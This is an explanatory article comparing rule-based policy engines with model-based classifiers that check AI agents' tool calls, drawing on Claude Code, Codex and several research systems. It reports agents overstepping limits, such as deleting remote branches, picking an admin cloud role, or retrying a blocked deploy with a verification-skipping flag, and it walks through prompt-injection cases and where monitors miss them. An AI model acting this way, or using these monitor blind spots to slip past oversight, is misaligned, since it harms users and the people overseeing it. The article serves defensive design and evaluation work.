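# Hand-written rules versus learned classifiers for monitoring AI agent actions

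## What an action monitor does and how it can decide

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or make payments. An action monitor is a component outside the agent that receives each operation the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. The two broad ways to build one are to write rules that ordinary software enforces and to have a second model judge each operation. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, use both, and people who build and study agents disagree about which to rely on more.

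### The agent loop and the checkpoint inside it

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The software around the model builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model answers and control returns to the user.

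The model never acts on the computer directly. It emits a request, and other software carries it out. The monitor checks each request before that happens. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude Code describes a session in which a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. A monitor would receive five requests: two commands, two file reads and one edit. The commands deserve the most attention because running a test suite executes whatever code the files contain, including code the agent has just written.

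The same documentation describes one way to install a check, called a hook, which is a function that runs before a tool call and can reject it. When a hook rejects a call, the agent receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output, and it usually tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

The number of actions a monitor reviews depends on where engineers place it. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, and only actions that need to leave the sandbox go to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected 7. The reviewer cannot stop any harm an agent does inside the sandbox. Claude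 Code instead uses fixed rules to allow file reads and edits inside the user's project, and sends shell commands, web requests and most other operations to a model.

### Blocking and alerting

Computer security has separate names for products that only report an action and products that can also stop it. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an intrusion detection system as software that automatically searches for signs of security incidents. An intrusion prevention system does the same and can also try to stop the incidents. Administrators can usually turn prevention on or off for each type of alert.

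A monitor that blocks actions must decide while the agent waits, and each false alarm delays legitimate work. An alert can come later, from a slower check that also uses the outcome of the action, but by then the email has been sent or the database table emptied. Later checks are used in practice. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 coding-agent products and lists audit logging, the recording of actions and decisions for later investigation, among the ten security mechanisms it found. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a model graded sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged for review. The model graded each session on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

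A monitor can also warn about a problem without blocking anything. When a Claude Code agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, the monitor can block the delegation. When the second agent returns its work, the monitor reviews what that agent did and, if something looks wrong, attaches a warning to the result and lets it through.

### Where harmful actions come from

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the feature that replaced the user's approval of each action with a check by a model. It gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

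- Overeager behaviour: the agent has the user's goal right and goes further than the user authorised. One user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local ones.
- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action reach, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
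- Prompt injection: an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and these redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, a remark that speaks only for that date.

A monitor does not need to establish the cause, because blocking the action works as a defence in all these cases. But the clues differ considerably. An injected command may send data to an address the user never mentioned. An overeager command tends to look like sensible problem-solving, and only comparing it with the user's request shows that it went too far. A model that conceals its aims may make requests that each look harmless, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating OpenAI's reviewer as protection against this.

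### Rules and learned monitors

A rule is a condition that people wrote or approved and that always gives the same decision for the same inputs. Anthropic's documentation includes a small example, a hook that runs before the agent writes or edits any file and protects files named .env, where developers often keep passwords and keys. If a user asks the agent to create such a file, the agent tries to and the hook denies the call. A policy engine is the software that checks each action against the rules and enforces the result.

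Many rules are lists of actions that the agent may or may not take. An allowlist names what the agent may do, and the policy engine refuses or questions everything else. NIST defines this approach as "default deny all or allow by exception". A denylist names what the agent may not do and permits the rest. An allowlist therefore stops commands that nobody foresaw, which a denylist would let run. A very broad allowlist entry removes most of this protection. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users had approved every command beginning with the word "python", and a Python script can do nearly anything that the user's account can do.

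A learned monitor uses a model to decide, either a small classifier trained on labelled examples or a large language model prompted to act as a judge. Anthropic and OpenAI both use prompted language models. Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the tools' output. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgment on each action and reasons at length only about those it flags. OpenAI's reviewer is a separate agent that weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Trębacz and colleagues write that, compared with traditional security systems, the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". The reviewer can take account of circumstances that nobody listed in advance, but nobody can be sure beforehand what it will decide.

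Some monitors look like both rules and classifiers. The prompt for Anthropic's classifier contains more than twenty block rules in plain English, covering actions such as disabling logs or pushing code straight to a project's main branch. The classifier is still a learned monitor, because a language model decides whether a given action falls under those rules. The same is true of what Anthropic calls hard denies, which are categories of action the classifier should never approve, such as sending private data to outsiders. A model still has to recognise that a particular upload belongs in the category. By contrast, a condition that a language model drafts, a person approves and ordinary code executes is a rule, because no model takes part when the action arrives.

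Unlike a learned classifier, a rule has a condition that a person wrote or approved and that another person could read. Repeatability alone does not distinguish the two, because a small classifier with fixed weights can also return the same answer to the same input every time.

### Counting the errors

Any monitor can flag a harmless action or let a harmful one through. In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 28.

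| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor lets through, 2 in 10, or 20%. Recall is the share it catches, the remaining 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, 20 in 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, 8 in 28, or about 29%. Most flags are wrong despite the low false-positive rate because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Overall accuracy isn't a useful measure here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 990 times in 1,000, compared with 978 for this one.

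Names for the same measure vary between fields. Anthropic calls the miss rate the "false-negative rate", and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calls precision the "Bayesian detection rate". Denominators also vary, which causes more confusion. The 7 rejections in OpenAI's count were about 1% of the actions that the reviewer examined and 0.07% of all the actions the agents took. Neither number is a false-positive rate, because the count does not show how many of the 7 rejected actions were harmful.

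### What intrusion detection offers, and where the parallel fails

Researchers worked with these error rates long before AI agents existed. Intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins and misuse in computer systems, dates back to about 1980. Its tools watch network traffic, system logs, running processes and changes to files and settings. Axelsson divides them by strategy. Signature detection searches for fixed patterns of behaviour defined in advance as undesirable. It should catch known attacks quickly, but it has difficulty with unknown ones, and someone has to keep the patterns up to date. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from that. It may therefore catch a new attack, or an abuse of legitimate privileges that no policy spells out. However, it uses a lot of computing resources, and an attacker may gradually train it to accept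 his activities as normal.

Intrusion detection is a useful parallel because it poses a similar problem. An automatic check runs over a long stream of events, nearly all of them harmless, and its designer must choose between patterns written by people and a model learned from data. A signature works much like an entry on a denylist. Anomaly detection is one form of learned monitor, but a language model acting as a judge differs from it because it can compare an action with a request and a policy as well as with past behaviour. The causes of incidents also overlap. NIST points out that many incidents involve no malice, as when someone mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong machine, and these resemble Anthropic's category of honest mistakes. Axelsson traces the idea of combining signatures with anomaly detection to two publications from 1988.

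An agent's monitor has an advantage over a traditional detector because it can read the user's request and check whether an action falls within it. A traditional detector has a security policy or a history of normal behaviour to go by, but seldom a statement of what the user is trying to do. The same command to delete a remote branch may be exactly what the user asked for or a serious overreach, depending on the request. Anthropic tested how much the request matters by giving its classifier the tool calls without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest harmful actions of any that Anthropic tried, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

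The other difference is that a monitor can tell an agent why it blocked an action, and the agent can try again. This makes false alarms less disruptive. Of the 7 rejections in OpenAI's count, 4 ended with the agent finding a safer route and 3 with a question to the user. But it also gives an overeager or hijacked agent more attempts. In one of the incidents that motivated Anthropic's design, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. Both companies therefore limit the number of tries. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex stops the run after repeated denials.

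### The positions in dispute

One view is that hand-written rules should make the decision, because people can read them, test them and predict what they will do. Another is that a model should decide, because whether an action is harmful depends on the context and on what the user asked for, and no list of rules can cover all of that. A third is that rules should decide the clear cases and a model the rest. Claude Code now works roughly this way. It applies the user's permission rules first, except for allow rules so broad that they would let any code run, and a classifier judges the actions these rules don't decide.

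The disagreement is about four things. Coverage is the range of harmful actions a design can recognise. False alarms are the harmless actions it stops, and they matter more the rarer real harm is. Resistance to attackers is how well a monitor holds up against people who study it to get past it. Burden is the work required of the people who write the rules, answer the prompts and investigate what the monitor flags.

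## The case for hand-written rules

The argument for rules starts from how attackers behave. Simon Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. He argues that if the defences against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, attackers would break into systems almost at once. A classifier that catches 99% of the injections in a test set has the same weakness, because attackers keep trying until one attempt works, rather than drawing their attempts at random from the test set.

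Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, applied this to Anthropic's classifier on the day it came out. He was unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, "since they're non-deterministic by nature", and preferred the fixed limits of a sandbox. In August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default, he agreed that it was better than asking people to approve every few steps, but he wanted independent confirmation of the company's results on prompt injection. He also described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper sends the user's data to an attacker. Because the request looks like routine setup, a rule that checked only the command's name would probably miss it too. Willison recommends limiting which data and tools the agent can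 reach, so that an agent that is tricked can leak little data.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about the agent itself in *Progent*, which describes a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules. A language model may act differently when someone rewords a request, and text planted in an email can change its plan without any visible sign. They conclude that a requirement such as "only send data to authorized recipients" should not rest on a model's reasoning at all. If a rule compares an account number with a stored one, an email claiming that the customer has approved the payment does not change the result. The rule also gives the same result whenever it compares the same numbers, and an auditor can read it.

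### One action through a policy engine

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) splits a policy engine into two parts. One part intercepts each tool call, and the other evaluates the rules using the tool's name, its arguments, the context and the agent's remaining budget. The engine then allows the call, denies it, asks a person to approve it, or alters it, for instance by removing a password. It logs the decision and the reason.

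Rules can conflict, so the order of testing matters. Progent takes the rules for the requested tool and tests those that forbid calls before those that allow them. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed, and if none holds, Progent blocks the call. After blocking a call, Progent by default returns a message explaining the refusal, but it can instead stop the agent or ask the user.

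Here is an invented example that combines these features. A shop's customer-service agent has a tool for issuing refunds, and the shop has written four rules for it, which the engine tests in this order:

1. Forbid the refund if it exceeds $500.
2. Forbid it if the recipient is not the card that paid for the order.
3. Ask an employee if it exceeds $100.
4. Allow it if the order belongs to the customer who is logged in.

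A customer wants $180 back for a pair of headphones. The agent opens the notes on the order, where an attacker has planted an instruction to send all refunds to a card ending in 9921, and the agent proposes a refund to that card. The engine intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system and extracts the tool, order number, amount and recipient. It looks up the order in the shop's database and finds that a card ending in 3058 paid for it. The amount is under the $500 limit, but the cards don't match, so the engine denies the call and tells the agent why. The agent tries again with the right card. The new call violates neither prohibition, but $180 is above the approval threshold, so the engine waits for an employee's approval.

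| Proposed call | Deciding rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $180 to the card ending in 9921 | Wrong recipient | Deny |
| $180 to the card ending in 3058 | Above $100 | Ask an employee |
| $40 to the paying card, customer's own order | Order belongs to customer | Allow |
| $40 to the paying card, someone else's order | None | Block by default |
| $40 of store credit, through another tool | None | Block by default |

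The engine has to get its facts from the shop's database. If it relied on the agent to report which card had paid, the wrong answer could come from the planted note. An employee's approval must also be specific. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that ties each confirmation to one exact call and lets the agent use it only once, so approval for one refund cannot be used for another.

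These four rules would still allow ten $95 refunds on the same order without an employee seeing any of them, because each rule checks only one call at a time.

### What a rule can depend on

A rule's strength depends heavily on the information it can use. The weakest rules match the text of a command. One of Sigdel and Baral's sample policies blocks shell commands that fit the pattern for deleting everything from the top directory down, but the pattern covers only some of the many ways to write that deletion or hide it in a script. Sankar and colleagues did not try to interpret general shell commands in LEANGUARD, which blocks any call whose effect it cannot determine. General shell commands made up 2,728 of the 5,792 calls it blocked for that reason.

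Rules are more reliable when a tool's arguments are structured. A refund tool, for example, takes the amount and recipient as separate, labelled values, so a rule can check the amount against a limit and the recipient against a list. Progent's rules can test numbers, list lengths, set membership and text patterns. In one of its examples, once an agent learns that the user's handle on the messaging service Slack is "alice", it may send Slack messages only to alice.

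Sigdel and Baral tried to measure what each kind of rule contributes. They replayed recorded tool calls in 225 simulated runs, after corrupting a fifth of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid. Lists of permitted and forbidden tools blocked none of the unsafe actions. Adding argument limits and budgets blocked 60%, and adding approvals and redaction raised this to 68%. The stricter policies also stopped a lot of useful work. Task success fell from 36% with the lists alone to 13% with argument limits and budgets, and to 7% with approvals and redaction. The tools were simulated and designed to fail often, so these rates don't predict how a real agent would fare.

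Rules can also depend on what happened earlier in the session. A cap of $200 on total refunds per order would close the hole in the shop's policy. LEANGUARD's rules can require that something was true at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once before, or that a condition has held ever since some earlier event. For instance, an agent might have to read an order before changing it. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses such rules against combinations of steps that look harmless one at a time, such as reading sensitive data and then opening a network connection.

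Ravindran and Deochake tested their rules on 20 scenarios and classified all of them correctly. Performance fell substantially when they removed the rules about combinations. A hand-coded scoring system and a language model also got all 20 right when they received the same structured facts about the tools and the task. On this small test, then, the formal rules were no more accurate than the model, but they had the advantage that a person could trace how each decision followed from the facts.

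### Rules about where data came from

The recipient check in the refund example works because the shop's database already holds the correct recipient, but often no such record exists. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder. If an attacker wrote that email, the address may belong to the attacker, and checking the address alone would not reveal this.

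CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, deals with this by provenance tracking, or recording where each piece of data came from. Willison explains that one language model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Here the program would fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder. A second model extracts the address. It reads the untrusted email but has no tools, so a planted instruction cannot make it send anything. Willison had proposed this two-model design in 2023, but the DeepMind researchers noticed that the second model could still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

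CaMeL closes this gap with its interpreter, the software that runs the program. The interpreter tags each variable with its source and who may read it, and passes those tags on to any variable derived from it. The email is untrusted, so the address taken from it is too. The rule for sending mail requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, CaMeL sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can ask the user. CaMeL doesn't have to recognise an attack for this to work, because the address stays untrusted however persuasive an injected instruction is.

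The protection has drawbacks. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) puts the loss in task success at 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. Someone must also write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that users who are asked for approval too often will start agreeing to everything.

NOMOS, a system that turns written company policies into rules, uses a simpler form of provenance. It stores facts only from tool results and from what the user has written. The agent's own claims are never stored, so if the agent is tricked into stating that "the user has approved this transfer", the monitor does not treat the statement as fact. In a set of banking tests, Yu and colleagues found that for seven of the nine attacker goals, the monitor only had to check whether the user had named the target of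 the action. Three rules covered every call directed at an attacker's account.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Some requirements cannot be enforced by any rules, however well written. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. He defined a policy broadly, as any test on the set of all runs a program could produce. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions.

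- The policy reduces to a test on single runs. There is some test p such that the program complies exactly when p(σ) is true for every possible run σ.
- A violation is final. If p is false for a partial run τ, it stays false however τ continues. The monitor cannot wait to see whether later steps put things right, because the program might stop before they happen.
- A violation shows up in finite time. If p is false for a run, it is already false after some finite number of steps.

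Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. Each requires that some particular bad thing never happen. An example is "Send no message after reading a file." The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file and, if so, block the next attempt to send a message.

"Every customer who pays receives the service" is not a safety property. A run in which the customer is still waiting could always continue with delivery, so the monitor can never declare the rule broken. The monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Likewise, it cannot make a shop's agent pay every refund it owes. Adding a deadline helps if the deadline counts steps, since the monitor can halt the program before the last one. A deadline in seconds also makes the rule a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it because it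 can't stop time from passing.

A monitor can't enforce secrecy exactly, for a different reason. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the actual run. It can enforce a stricter rule instead. Forbidding all messages after a file read prevents leaks from files, but it also blocks messages that contain nothing from the file. CaMeL's rule on recipients similarly holds up sending to a legitimate address found in an unfamiliar email, as well as to an attacker's.

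Schneider's result applies to any monitor that sees only the steps so far, though it is sometimes taken as a limit on rules alone. A language model in the same position might guess, perhaps often correctly, that the agent is about to do harm, but it cannot guarantee delivery or secrecy either. Monitors that can insert their own actions or delay the agent's can enforce somewhat more.

### Policies that a model drafts

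Writing a separate policy for every task would take too long, so several systems have a language model draft the rules and leave enforcement to ordinary code. In Progent, the model reads the user's request and writes a policy that allows only the tools and arguments the task seems to need. When the agent learns something new, the model proposes an update. The new information may include an attacker's text, so Progent checks each update with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true. The solver checks whether the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. If so, the update adds no permissions and takes effect at once, as when it limits Slack messages to alice. Any update that adds a permission, such as emailing a stranger, needs approval.

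Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. The initial policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5%. The 1.0% figure comes from a setting that approved every policy expansion automatically, which they chose as a worst case. No person wrote or reviewed the rules for each task in that setting, so the figure supports deterministic enforcement more than human authorship. When a person reviewed the initial policy and the expansions, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates needed review.

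Yu and colleagues ran Progent again on the banking tasks with a smaller open-weight model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, but success on ordinary tasks dropped from 79.2% to 62.5%. Their own system, NOMOS, stopped all the attacks and completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that got past Progent involved two requests, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". The user hadn't named an account, so a policy based on the request couldn't restrict the payment to the right one. NOMOS instead uses the bank's standing policy and lets the agent pay only people whom the user named or had paid before. This rule also made it refuse to pay a legitimate bill, because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

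NOMOS is most useful for showing what goes wrong when a model translates a written policy into rules. A model extracts candidate rules from each clause five times, and ordinary code checks them and keeps those that appear in a majority of the attempts. On τ²-bench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents have to follow a company's policy, 36.7% of the candidates for an airline and 13.2% of those for a retailer had structural defects, meaning that they named real tools but could not work as intended. For example, the retailer's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

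Simple checks in code caught these drafting mistakes. The code looks up which tools can satisfy a rule's condition and makes sure the rule does not block them. It also checks that each tool has the argument the rule refers to, and that confirmation requirements apply only to actions that change something. A larger, more capable model made some of the same mistakes, so the checks were still needed. They can miss conflicts between rules, because two rules can each pass while each blocks the tools that would satisfy the other's condition.

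With the corrected rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline's agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer's. The airline agent still seems to have been able to do its work under NOMOS. Its state-changing calls fell from 353 to 116, but the number that complied with the policy hardly changed, going from 119 to 113. Task success also improved on most of the measures that Yu and colleagues used.

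### Proving that the engine is right

A policy engine is software, so it may have bugs. LEANGUARD addresses this with Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues used a formal logic of time to define what a policy means, separately from the code that evaluates it, and proved that the code always matches the definition. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so they don't slow down individual decisions.

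The engine allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and every check ran without an error. The last condition guards against missing data. For example, a rule might block a refund if the order is marked as already refunded. If the order's record fails to load, LEANGUARD refuses the refund, while an engine without this condition might treat the order as unmarked and pay out.

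Sankar and colleagues tested each of five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, on 278 τ²-bench tasks. The policies for the three businesses came to 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean.

| | No guard | Guard, bare denial | Guard, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations a model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

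The zeros follow from the design, because the engine runs nothing that the policy forbids. The small drop in task success is more interesting. Success fell by a statistically significant 3.8 points when the agent learned only that its call had not run. With feedback that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, it fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance. Results with feedback varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model to a loss of 6.5 for the largest.

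The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 unguarded conversations, a much lower violation rate than Yu and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The studies used different models, but a good part of the gap probably comes from how they counted actions taken without the customer's consent. Sankar and colleagues could not tell from the recordings whether a customer had confirmed an action, so they left these violations out and described 33 as a minimum. Yu and colleagues counted them, and their airline figure drops from 66.3% to 36.8% under a looser reading of the confirmation clause.

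Formal rules also make it possible to compute a correction to a denied call. Lean can search for a small change to the call and prove that the policy would accept the result. It found such a change for 88 of the 252 denials caused by the call's arguments, typically in about two milliseconds, and 64 of those changes redirected a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran this search only on recorded conversations, so no agent has yet received such a correction while working.

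### Determinism is not correctness

The main objection is that a deterministic engine will enforce a bad policy just as faithfully as a good one. Instead of a model making mistakes when it judges an action, someone makes them when writing the rule. A model drafted the LEANGUARD policies and people corrected them by hand. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs would not reveal a requirement that was misread or left out in that process. In the last row of the table, the judge still flagged 6.5% of the guarded conversations, although the engine had approved every call in them. Some of those flags were the judge's own errors, but others concerned requirements that were not in the formal policy.

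Schneider noted in 2000 that his own example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file, works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message. Some of those ways may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system, so the policy's author has to know the system well enough to find them all.

A correct rule can also be unsuitable for the agent's task. Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on a second benchmark, DTap, with a policy that let agents read data but not change it. The policy cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the success rate on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. About half of the ordinary tasks lost were medical ones in which the engine blocked the agent from registering the patient. In telecom, where the tasks required no changes to data, the agents lost no ordinary tasks, and the success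 rate of direct attacks still fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

Even a perfect policy on tool calls can't prevent every harm. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product among several that the user would accept, where every call the agent makes is one the task needs. An agent that gives a customer false information in its reply also makes no harmful call. Advocates of learned monitors criticize rules most over coverage, meaning how much of what people want from a monitor can be put into rules.

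Defenders of rules reply that a mistake in a policy is easier to find than a mistake in a model, because it happens every time. For example, Yu and colleagues' compiler was given a clause telling a telecom agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and it produced the opposite rule, which forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed all the structural checks. But when they replayed it over recordings of successful conversations, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests, which made it obvious that something was wrong. They could then remove the rule from that tool and be certain that the error was gone.

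This works best for rules that block too much, because the refused work shows the problem, whereas a rule that blocks too little may go unnoticed until an attack succeeds. In another of Yu and colleagues' tests, on messaging tasks, the compiler attached a prohibition to a tool that lacked the argument the prohibition was supposed to check. The prohibition therefore never took effect, and attacks got through in 15 of 105 trials. An automatic check later found the fault and substituted a broader rule. After that, no attacks got through, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

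## The case for learned monitors

Supporters of learned monitors argue that whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user wanted or what the action does in a particular setting, and that nobody can list all such cases beforehand. In one incident that Anthropic recorded, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Deleting jobs is routine, but this one might have belonged to a colleague. A rule against deleting jobs would also have blocked the right deletion, and a rule protecting other people's jobs would have needed a reliable record of who owned each one.

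In another case, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. Anthropic's configuration guide gives a similar example. Asking an agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a codebase, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. A rule that checks only the command must treat the force-push the same way in both cases.

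Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push" mid-session, Claude Code's classifier blocks pushes even though its standing rules allow them. With a policy engine, somebody would have to write a rule. But the classifier takes the limit from the conversation each time it checks an action, so the limit is lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

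The same shell command can have very different effects in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a command commonly used to remove old build files and recompile a program. A file in the project, the Makefile, determines what the command removes. In one sample project it deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. No rule about the command's wording could distinguish the two cases, and neither could a model that receives only the wording. This is a serious weakness of the learned monitors now in use.

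### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Claude Code handles most actions with fixed rules, without calling the classifier. The rules let the agent edit most project files without a check, because the user can review those edits later through version control. The classifier that checks the remaining actions is a general-purpose Claude model with a long prompt. It was Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, and by November the default was Sonnet 5.

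Part of the prompt is fixed and explains how to interpret actions and requests. Customers can edit the rest, which describes the systems they trust, the actions to block and the exceptions. They write this part in prose, and Anthropic suggests describing the infrastructure as they would to a new engineer. The classifier then evaluates an action roughly as follows.

1. It establishes what the action would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the script. A chain of commands counts as one action.
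2. It checks the hard denies, such as sending private data to outsiders. A match blocks the action, whatever the user has said.
3. It checks the other block rules and their exceptions. For instance, the agent may install a software package if the project's files already declare it.
4. If a block rule still applies, the classifier looks for the user's consent. It lifts the block only if the user directly and specifically described this action.

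In the case of the cancelled job, the classifier would receive the words "cancel my job", the agent's query and a command to delete a job with a particular number. The classifier should block the command because deletion is destructive and the user never gave that number. The agent could then ask whether this is the right job, and a reply naming the job and its deletion would normally clear the block. A vaguer reply, such as "you can force-push", doesn't clear a block because it doesn't specify the branch. Each approval covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

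When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. In most sessions the reason is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

By November, Anthropic listed more than forty kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default. Some would be easy to write as patterns, such as the standard commands for tearing down cloud infrastructure. Others call for judgment, such as disabling a test that guards access control or redirecting a program's traffic to an outside host that "doesn't fit the task". The length of the list weakens the claim that nobody can write the cases down, but the model adds the ability to apply a loosely worded entry to a command that its author never imagined. The policy is also easy to change, because that only requires editing text. The defaults blocked pushing code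 straight to the main branch in March but allowed it by November.

### Why the classifier sees so little

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't cause a bad decision. For example, an agent might write that "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and a classifier with this explanation in its input might treat it as true.

Tool results are removed from the classifier's input because planted instructions arrive there. For example, the agent might read a file telling it to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and propose to do so. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but the command would send passwords to an address the user didn't mention, which is enough for the classifier to block it. A separate probe scans tool results for likely injections and warns the agent about them, but doesn't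 decide on actions.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions. The company's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to frame the decision.

Because of the missing information, the classifier can't determine whether the agent in the cancelled-job example got the job's number from the cluster or made it up. It also can't determine that a code repository is public from a command whose output says so, because it doesn't receive the output. Anthropic has since supplied some of these facts in a safer way. Before a command that would discard unsaved work runs, ordinary software checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. The classifier now receives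 the project's file of standing instructions too, so a line such as "never force push" informs its decisions as well as the agent's.

### Accuracy in March 2026

The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". The second stage receives the same prompt, except that the final instruction asks for careful reasoning about the flagged action. It can clear a false alarm, but it doesn't review actions that the first stage let through.

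Anthropic tested this on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, on 52 real overeager actions, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The synthetic attempts included uploading sensitive files and hiding passwords in web addresses, and many were disguised.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
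| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed some correct ones. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which agents were trying to help and went too far. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on about 9 misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or a later review flagged.

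In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated an earlier approval as covering a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These misses are a problem for the case for learned monitors, because models are supposed to be better than rules at interpreting what the user agreed to.

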